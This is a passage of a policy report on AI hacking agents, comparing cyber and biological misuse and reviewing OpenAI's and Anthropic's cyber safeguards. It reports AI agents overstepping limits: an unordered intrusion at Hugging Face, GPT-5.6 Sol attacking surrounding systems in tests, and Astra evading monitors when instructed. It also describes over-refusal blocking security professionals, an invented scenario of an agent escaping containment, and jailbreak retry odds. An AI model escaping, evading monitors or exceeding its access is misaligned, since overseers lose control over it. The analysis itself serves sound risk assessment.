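The researchers regard the result as a rough sketch, and it depends on what an attack requires. If a campaign needed six months of expert work, the range would be 2030 to early 2032. A success rate of 50% may also be too low for steps that an intruder can try only once. At 80% reliability, the model behind the software figure managed tasks of only 55 minutes, and the same formula gives mid-2030 instead of late 2028.

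Hacking ability has since improved faster than the study's trend. By that trend, models should have managed tasks of about 2.7 hours in February 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.3 Codex "High" for hacking. In tests reported by The Decoder, that model managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a small token budget but 10.5 hours with a larger one, which the trend would not have reached until mid-2027. Starting from 10.5 hours and using the six-month doubling time from those tests moves the hacking date from 2030 to spring 2028. The comparison is rough, because AISI's measurement used different tasks and perhaps a different budget.

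GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of the Zero Energy network is further evidence that the later end of the range is too cautious for hacking skill alone. But the takeover took hours rather than months, no security team was watching, and AISI supplied the computers. Nobody has publicly shown an agent that keeps a campaign going for months while paying for its own computing and escaping defenders trying to remove it. By December 2026, agents were much closer to meeting the hacking half of the definition than the survival half.

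### Agents that sustain themselves

An agent that could survive on its own would resemble a disease more closely than any worm does. The researchers illustrate this with an invented scenario set in 2029. American intelligence agencies test an agent inside an isolated system. It finds a flaw in the isolation software and escapes into a classified network. Staff spend weeks removing it and believe they have succeeded. Months later, a hacking group with familiar methods starts attacking cloud companies in several countries.

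Such an agent might fund itself by stealing money or using hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers consider this scenario more speculative than deliberate misuse, and unlikely with the earliest agents that meet their definition. It could start with a design fault, an attacker taking over the agent, or unexpected interactions between several agents.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that runaway software would be worse than a runaway physical weapon, because the weapon stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep running. They also expect states to design military agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, so an agent that escaped would already be suited to causing severe harm.

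Their comparison leaves out the computing power AI needs. The Morris worm was small enough to run on the machines it infected, but a large model cannot run on a hijacked office computer or router. An agent that relies on one could therefore copy itself only as fast as it found suitable hardware. It could instead control many victims' computers from a few powerful machines, but defenders who found those machines could then stop the whole operation at once. Smaller models weaken this limit. Ordinary graphics processors were enough in *Big Enough to Break Out*, and Just Security describes small models that intruders could leave on a victim's computers to make decisions there.

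The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered, is the closest real event so far. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off.

The hosted model H and the open-weight model W differ most in whether anyone can stop their agents once they begin spreading. H's provider can cut off the agents' access to the model, which stops them unless somebody has stolen H's weights or the agents can switch to another model. W's agents could carry the weights with them to any machine powerful enough to run them. Nobody could recall those copies, much as nobody can recall a virus after its release.

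### What victims can undo

Victims of a cyberattack can often restore their computers, but they can't make stolen information secret again. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days after the NotPetya attack, partly because a power cut had happened to disconnect a server in Ghana that held the only surviving copy of some essential records. Paying the ransom would not have helped, because NotPetya's makers had no way to unlock the files. An intruder can also make recovery harder by tampering with backups, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did to one victim.

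A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't undo the exposure of someone's medical history or political opinions. GTG-50029 put such information into a searchable database, and if that database were deleted, any copies others had made would outlast it. Most of the intrusions in Anthropic's cases targeted data, so the usual assumption that cyber harm is reversible fits them poorly.

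Death is irreversible in either field, and a cyberattack on a hospital or a water supply could cause deaths. But a biological attack harms bodies directly, while most intrusions harm computers and records first. Hospital staff may be able to switch to paper, or a water company to manual controls, before anybody is hurt. A contagious disease may also become permanent. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and that took a worldwide campaign lasting decades. Reversibility therefore favours stricter rules for biological misuse than for ransomware or sabotage that spares the backups. The difference in reversibility is much less clear for the theft of personal data.

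### How quickly defenders can repair a flaw

Software fixes are faster and cheaper to distribute than medical ones. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. Manufacturers then had to make every dose, and health workers had to inject it. Once programmers have fixed a software flaw, they can send copies of the fix worldwide within minutes at almost no cost.

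Two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, show how much work can come before and after that moment. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run commands on a website's server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it. Each possible repair risked slowing PHP down, opening it to other attacks or breaking programs that depended on it. The small security team couldn't agree on one, and work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

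On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair took 71 days, with people eventually working around the clock. The flaws' identification numbers leaked online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the PHP project published emergency fixes the next day. AI had helped researchers find the problem, but people still had to choose a repair that would not break much of the web.

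Some attackers had started before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes appeared. Whittaker infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

A wave of successful attacks did not follow. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Even so, banks in Japan went offline. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) describes attempts by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers used to hijack more. If these attempts had succeeded widely, each new victim could have become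 a source of further attacks, and the number of new sources per day would probably have risen. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) instead recorded a steady 130 or so new sources a day from 23 to 25 October.

Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that by 29 October one security company had seen at least six successful attacks, and another had described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers connected to the US government. The attacker in that campaign had adapted the PHP attack to a particular firewall and combined it with a second flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted and says that it gave the intruder full control of 25 servers.

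The outcome is encouraging but is little evidence of how well repairs would work against capable agents. Whittaker credits the researchers' secrecy, which let the largest web hosts install fixes before the public announcement, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. The security analyst Sanabria believed in late October that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Calif and another company had working programs but did not release them. If an agent could build its own, the lack of a working public program would no longer offer protection.

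Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of break-ins, because the quick response may be one reason there were so few. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one left over from an incomplete October repair. Arghire (2026) adds in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that another flaw had been public for almost four weeks while users waited for a fix.

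### Systems that stay vulnerable

A patch helps only the owners who can install it. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Anyone running those versions has to upgrade to a newer one, which may not run their existing programs, or rely on outside protection such as a filter that blocks known attacks.

Other owners don't know they have a problem. InfoQ reports that system operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all. Sanabria points out that PHP runs inside old home routers, network storage devices and office equipment, often as part of a control page that people don't think of as a website. The manufacturer may have stopped updating such a device years ago. Sanabria considers the risk low as long as outsiders can't reach the device, but an intruder already inside the network may be able to reach it.

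Machinery that has to keep running is even harder to update. A power company can't restart its control systems whenever an update appears, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software in a scanner. The institute's researchers also say that regional utilities, healthcare providers and the maintainers of free software struggle to keep up with existing good practice.

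Average repair times can obscure the systems that can't be repaired. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 computers, 100 of which can't be repaired. The owners of the other 900 can install a fix, and each week half of those who haven't done so install it. After ten weeks, about 90% of the computers are safe, but nearly all the rest will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces or disconnects them. An agent that searches for old flaws at low cost could keep finding those 100 computers, for which software's advantage over medicine largely disappears.

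### One event or many

Intrusions by AI agents usually cause separate harms, so a provider or security team can learn from the first few and prevent some of the rest, although they have less time to do this when attacks run in parallel. In an outbreak of a contagious disease, every case follows from the same release, so catching the attacker once the disease is spreading doesn't prevent further cases.

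A developer can accept more risk before release when harm would come in separate incidents, because it can start with moderate restrictions, watch for misuse and tighten the restrictions after the first incidents. But if a single failure could start an outbreak, the developer may have no second chance to correct the rules. This is a good reason to be more cautious about contagious organisms than about an agent that breaks into one company at a time.

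Shared software and suppliers make the difference between cyber and biological misuse less clear, because one successful attack can reach many victims. NotPetya began with one accounting program and hit companies on several continents. A reliable attack on a single flaw in PHP could likewise have harmed a large part of the web. An assessor should therefore ask how many victims one success could expose, as well as how many attacks an agent can run. A model that can compromise software used by thousands of shops belongs in a different class from one that can take over poorly defended shops one at a time.

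### Is biology still worse?

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, argues that biological threats are more dangerous because they copy themselves and because attackers have an advantage over defenders. It adds that biological ability is harder to measure. Developers can watch a hacking model find and exploit a flaw on a test network. A biology model's danger is likely to emerge gradually, as it becomes more helpful to people working in a lab, so developers may not know when it has become dangerous.

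Self-replication is the most convincing of these reasons, at least for contagious organisms and while agents can't sustain themselves. The attacker's advantage distinguishes the fields less clearly, because the institute's researchers believe attackers already have one in hacking too. The difficulty of measuring risk supports caution in biology, but it reflects how well people understand the risk, which better tests could change. Tests of hacking agents on undefended networks also leave much unmeasured.

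The strongest reply is that software can act at once, as SecureBio itself acknowledges. Laboratory work takes time, which gives suppliers, colleagues and the police chances to notice. A hacking agent may break into a system within minutes of a harmful request, so the model's safeguards may be among the last barriers before the victim's defences. Hacking has fewer barriers before an attack than biology does, but usually more ways to contain the damage afterwards.

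The missing premise is therefore only partly true. For an agent that breaks into separate networks under an operator's direction, the lack of contagion and the possibility of repair are still reasons for somewhat looser rules than those for contagious organisms. These reasons are weaker if the agent is mainly used to steal personal data, or if its targets can't be repaired. They would largely disappear for an agent that could spread and survive by itself, especially one built on an open-weight model.

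Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, which is a separate reason for leniency that autonomy does not remove. The PHP Foundation used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to search its code and an OpenAI tool to check whether reported attacks worked. Blocking either use would have made the code harder to repair, however dangerous the same abilities were in an attacker's hands. A small team with too few experts also gains the most from a tool that can work without expert help.

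## Choosing safeguards from the results

Blocking a hacking agent also takes help away from defenders, so a developer needs a measure that deals with the particular risk that has grown. Each failed reason for leniency supports a different one:

| Test result | Measure it supports | Conditions for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners with the agent break into targets that only skilled people could enter before | Limits on who may use the model for attack work, such as breaking into networks or building exploits | The provider can check its customers and block everyone else |
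| Investigators can no longer identify operators from the victims' evidence | Identity checks, records of use, protection against stolen keys, and staff who answer victims quickly | The model runs on servers whose owner keeps records |
| The agent achieves much more than the best public alternative | Restricted release, with selected defenders getting the model first | No equivalent is public, and defenders can make use of the extra time |

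These measures can't replace one another. Identity checks don't restore the skill barrier, because a beginner can pass them. Restricting release to selected defenders doesn't help investigators find an attacker who has stolen a defender's key.

Scale affects how strict each measure should be. If an operator can attack 400 organisations in a week instead of five, a wrongly approved customer can do far more damage. The provider then needs to check customers more thoroughly and have a way to notice similar intrusions across several accounts.

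### When a reason fails only for open-weight models

In the invented tracing test, investigators identified most people who used the hosted model H through their own accounts, but few who ran the open-weight model W on their own computers. Someone might conclude that hacking agents are untraceable and H's provider should therefore block attack work for everyone.

That block would restrict H, whose users investigators can usually find, and would not help identify W's users. It might also push some attackers to W, where they leave fewer traces. The test supports better protection against stolen keys for H, because most attackers who used them stayed hidden. It also supports caution before release for W, because nobody can add identity checks to copies that people have already downloaded.

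### Decisions for H and W

Both models can take over weakly defended networks, even for beginners, but usually fail against well-defended ones. Neither can spread by itself. Suppose H comes out first, and that without any blocks it would let attackers cause $10 million more harm a month than they could with the best open-weight model. Its provider considers two blocks for customers it has not vetted:

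| Block | Harm prevented each month | Cost to legitimate users each month |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: no break-ins or exploit-building | $6 million (60%) | $2 million |
| Broad: no searching for flaws either | A further $1 million (10%) | A further $5 million |

Only the narrow block is worth having. The provider should also check identities and keep records, which preserve H's traceability and burden honest users little. These rules are stricter than most companies' cyber rules in 2025 but looser than biology-level safeguards.

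W's developer can't block anything after publishing the weights, so it has to choose between publishing now and hosting the model for a while. Suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months. Publishing W now would add $50 million of harm in that time. Hosting it with the narrow block would prevent 60% of this, or $30 million, and cost legitimate users $20 million in total, so W's developer should wait to publish.

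Changing one fact at a time shows how firm these decisions are.

If H could also take over most well-defended networks, the extra harm might rise to $100 million a month. The broad block would then prevent a further $10 million of harm at a cost of $5 million, so H would deserve something close to biology-level safeguards, with selected defenders getting access first. The broad block is worth its cost once the extra harm passes $50 million a month. For W, the case for waiting would be much stronger, and five months may be too short if nobody else is about to publish an equivalent.

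If attackers can already download a model as good as H, the extra harm might fall to $1 million a month, caused by people who can't run the download. The narrow block would prevent $600,000 of that and cost $2 million, so the provider should drop it and keep the identity checks and records. The block stops being worth its cost when the extra harm falls below about $3.3 million a month. W's developer also has little reason to wait, since its model would add almost no extra harm.

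**Reliable tracing.** Suppose H's provider can stop 80% of the original $10 million in harm without a block, by spotting attacks and cancelling accounts and stolen keys. The narrow block would then prevent 60% of the remaining $2 million, or $1.2 million, which is less than it costs. But if tracing only identifies attackers months later and deters 10% of the harm, the block would still prevent $5.4 million and the provider should keep it. W's developer could publish at once if fear of arrest deterred more than a third of the harm. No method described so far traces people who run a model on their own computers reliably enough for that.

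No real developer knows these figures so precisely. If plausible estimates lead to different decisions, H's provider can start with the stricter rule and relax it later. W's developer can't correct a mistake after publication, so uncertainty gives it a stronger reason to delay.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Developers have moved towards the narrow block with exceptions for vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one such scheme in February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. A request to find flaws in "my code" can come from the code's owner or from a thief, so OpenAI decided to give fuller help to people whose identity and purpose it could trust. It still prohibited them from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission. The company expected capable open-weight models to appear soon and wanted defenders to benefit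 first.

In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants, including large banks and security companies. OpenAI also gave smaller organisations credits to use its models, including Calif, the company whose researcher reported the PHP flaw in August.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) then divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attack work with specialised models. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login:

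| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The figures measure willingness to respond, not whether the attack would work, but they show that the important boundary is between Blue and Red. Although Blue removes the separate filters around the model, the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests.

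OpenAI has since restricted access further. In August individuals could get either tier, but OpenAI now accepts applications for Red only from organisations. Its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Even Red users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful.

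Some defenders can benefit from the models without direct access to them. Under a partner scheme, OpenAI lets approved security companies use the models on a client's behalf, within an agreed scope.

Trusted Access is like biology-level safeguards in that only vetted users get the fuller help. It is now similarly strict about attack work, but not about cybersecurity as a whole, because anyone can still ask for help with reviewing and repairing code.

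### OpenAI's measures for Astra

OpenAI added further protections to GPT-6 Astra before its September release because it was rated Critical for hacking. In an OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and filters outside the model may stop some requests that the model accepts. Retrying can still raise an attacker's chance of success, so the company also needs to detect repeated attempts. OpenAI's monitoring links a high-risk user's conversations, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from such users.

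OpenAI also watches for harmful actions that no user wanted. In a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In normal use, software checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded such monitors when testers told it to.

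For the first release, OpenAI gave advanced cyber access only to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. By December it had done so only in part. Blue users get fuller help from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation is also approved for Red.

The refusals and limited access resemble biology-level safeguards in strictness and form, at least for attack work. Monitoring Astra's own actions is different in both respects, because it protects against what the agent itself might do rather than keeping knowledge from a customer.

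### Anthropic's request-level blocking

Anthropic adapted its main biology safeguard to hacking. According to AppSec Santa (2026), the company began screening each cyber request in real time with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. By July, its Opus and Sonnet models were blocking both prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work with a defensive use. Customers could apply online for an exception only for the defensive work.

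Security professionals soon had requests blocked. AppSec Santa describes a refusal to discuss how a worm that attacked Claude Code stole login tokens. Helton (2026) reports a refusal in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, after asking Claude Code about new configuration options in a programming tool. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but they are examples of the disruption an assessor has to count.

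For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted more of these errors. It set a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The wider margin prevents a larger share of attacks but also burdens honest users more.

The blocking takes much the same form as biology-level safeguards. It is nearly as strict for break-ins and exploit-building, but not for the ordinary security work that Anthropic still means to allow.

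### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's exceptions have become more detailed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, response to incidents, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations |
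| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An individual must show a photo ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, or damage in the physical world.

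Anthropic may also turn down a genuine organisation, for example if a government could force it to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The programme also addresses lost traceability. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep data about their use, though some organisations are exempt. Members who use access keys must replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that period would still have about an 80% chance of lasting long enough for a 34-hour operation like the theft from a software supplier. The rule would have been more useful against the criminal who used one stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys.

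The programme has the same form as the exemptions Anthropic grants from its biology safeguards. Red Team and Specialized Access are also comparable in strictness to those exemptions. Defense Access is looser because an individual can get it without belonging to an institution.

### The restricted release of Mythos

*US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Anthropic first responded to Claude Mythos's hacking abilities by withholding the whole model from the public. The company gave it to selected partners so that they could secure critical software, an effort called Project Glasswing. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

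This measure fits the third row of the decision table better than the companies' other measures do. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits, so attackers had no public equivalent and defenders could benefit from a head start.

Anthropic has since loosened the restriction considerably. Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher who passes the identity check can use one, though the safeguards vary by tier. Better vetting may explain the change, because Anthropic had said it would block high-risk work only until it could limit access to trusted users. The existence of a public equivalent doesn't explain it, because the change came in October, a month before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges.

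Under the original release, most people could not use the model even for harmless purposes, so the restrictions were stricter than biology-level safeguards and different in form. The current arrangement resembles those safeguards in form but is less strict for people who do defensive work.

### The US government's intervention in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

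The government was concerned that people might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. But an unnamed official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. Outsiders can't tell who was right without details of the method for bypassing the safeguards.

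Anthropic later proposed a scale for such disputes. It rates a jailbreak by how much more it lets attackers do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A shared scale might at least have made the two sides' disagreement more specific.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. These explain the timing more simply than the availability of comparable models elsewhere, though *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) may be right that this availability made the restriction hard to sustain.

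The order differed from biology-level safeguards in both strictness and form. It covered every use of the models, even harmless ones, but only for foreigners. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that American citizens could in theory have kept their access. An American criminal would have needed no vetting. The order therefore matches none of the measures in the decision table, though it would make more sense as a defence against foreign governments.

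What replaced it is unclear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so the public didn't know which models the framework covered.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Biologists sometimes argue that a dangerous finding should stay unpublished, but security researchers usually publish a flaw once a fix exists. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained why the two companies were withholding findings about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which their researchers had separately discovered using unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects the findings to a warning that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had issued three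 days earlier.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting programming mistakes won't remove them. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended. Neither company considers the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

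The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is about as strict as biology-level safeguards, and stricter in one respect, because even vetted defenders have no announced way to get the methods. The new limits on the models also take a similar form. Keeping a discovery secret is a different kind of measure, more like withholding a dangerous laboratory result than filtering a customer's requests.

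Much of the secrecy is justified because the repair is slow. Autonomy and scale add little to that justification, since one person with the right method could do serious damage. But secrecy can only allow more time for the repair. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is a reason to expect others will too, and by the statement's own account, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

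### Common errors

A capability rating describes what a model can do, and sometimes only what its developer can't rule out, as with OpenAI's first finding on Astra. Assessors wrongly treat it as proof of harm when they predict damage from a "Critical" rating without estimating how many people would misuse the model or what its safeguards would stop. The rating alone doesn't show how much help an attacker would get. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same level, High, although one completed 1.5% of advanced requests for ordinary users and the other completed 95.0% for Red customers.

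The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that an agent can do most of the work in an intrusion. It doesn't show that beginners could do the same, because the operators belonged to a well-resourced group. It also doesn't measure the gain over public tools, because nobody ran the same campaign without the model. Anthropic detected the group and connected it to a state, which is evidence that attacks through hosted models can still be traced.

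An assessor can find this error by listing the evidence for each failed reason in a separate row. If the same case appears in every row, and the only evidence in one row is a general remark about how alarming the case was, the reason in that row has not been tested.

Assessors can err by keeping an outdated baseline. The signs are that an assessment gives no date for the public alternatives or compares a new model with tools that attackers no longer rely on. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, an assessor who still compared Mythos 5 with the open-weight models of June 2026 would exaggerate the benefit of blocking Mythos 5. Someone who assumed that K3.1 Pro also matched GPT-6.2 Astra would understate the benefit of blocking Astra.

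Descriptions of safeguards go out of date just as quickly. A description of Anthropic's programme written in July would leave out the three tiers, and a description of Daybreak written in August would wrongly include individuals among those who could apply for Red. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 avoids part of the problem because it blocks searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The rule can stay the same when those models improve, but somebody has to repeat the comparison after each major release.
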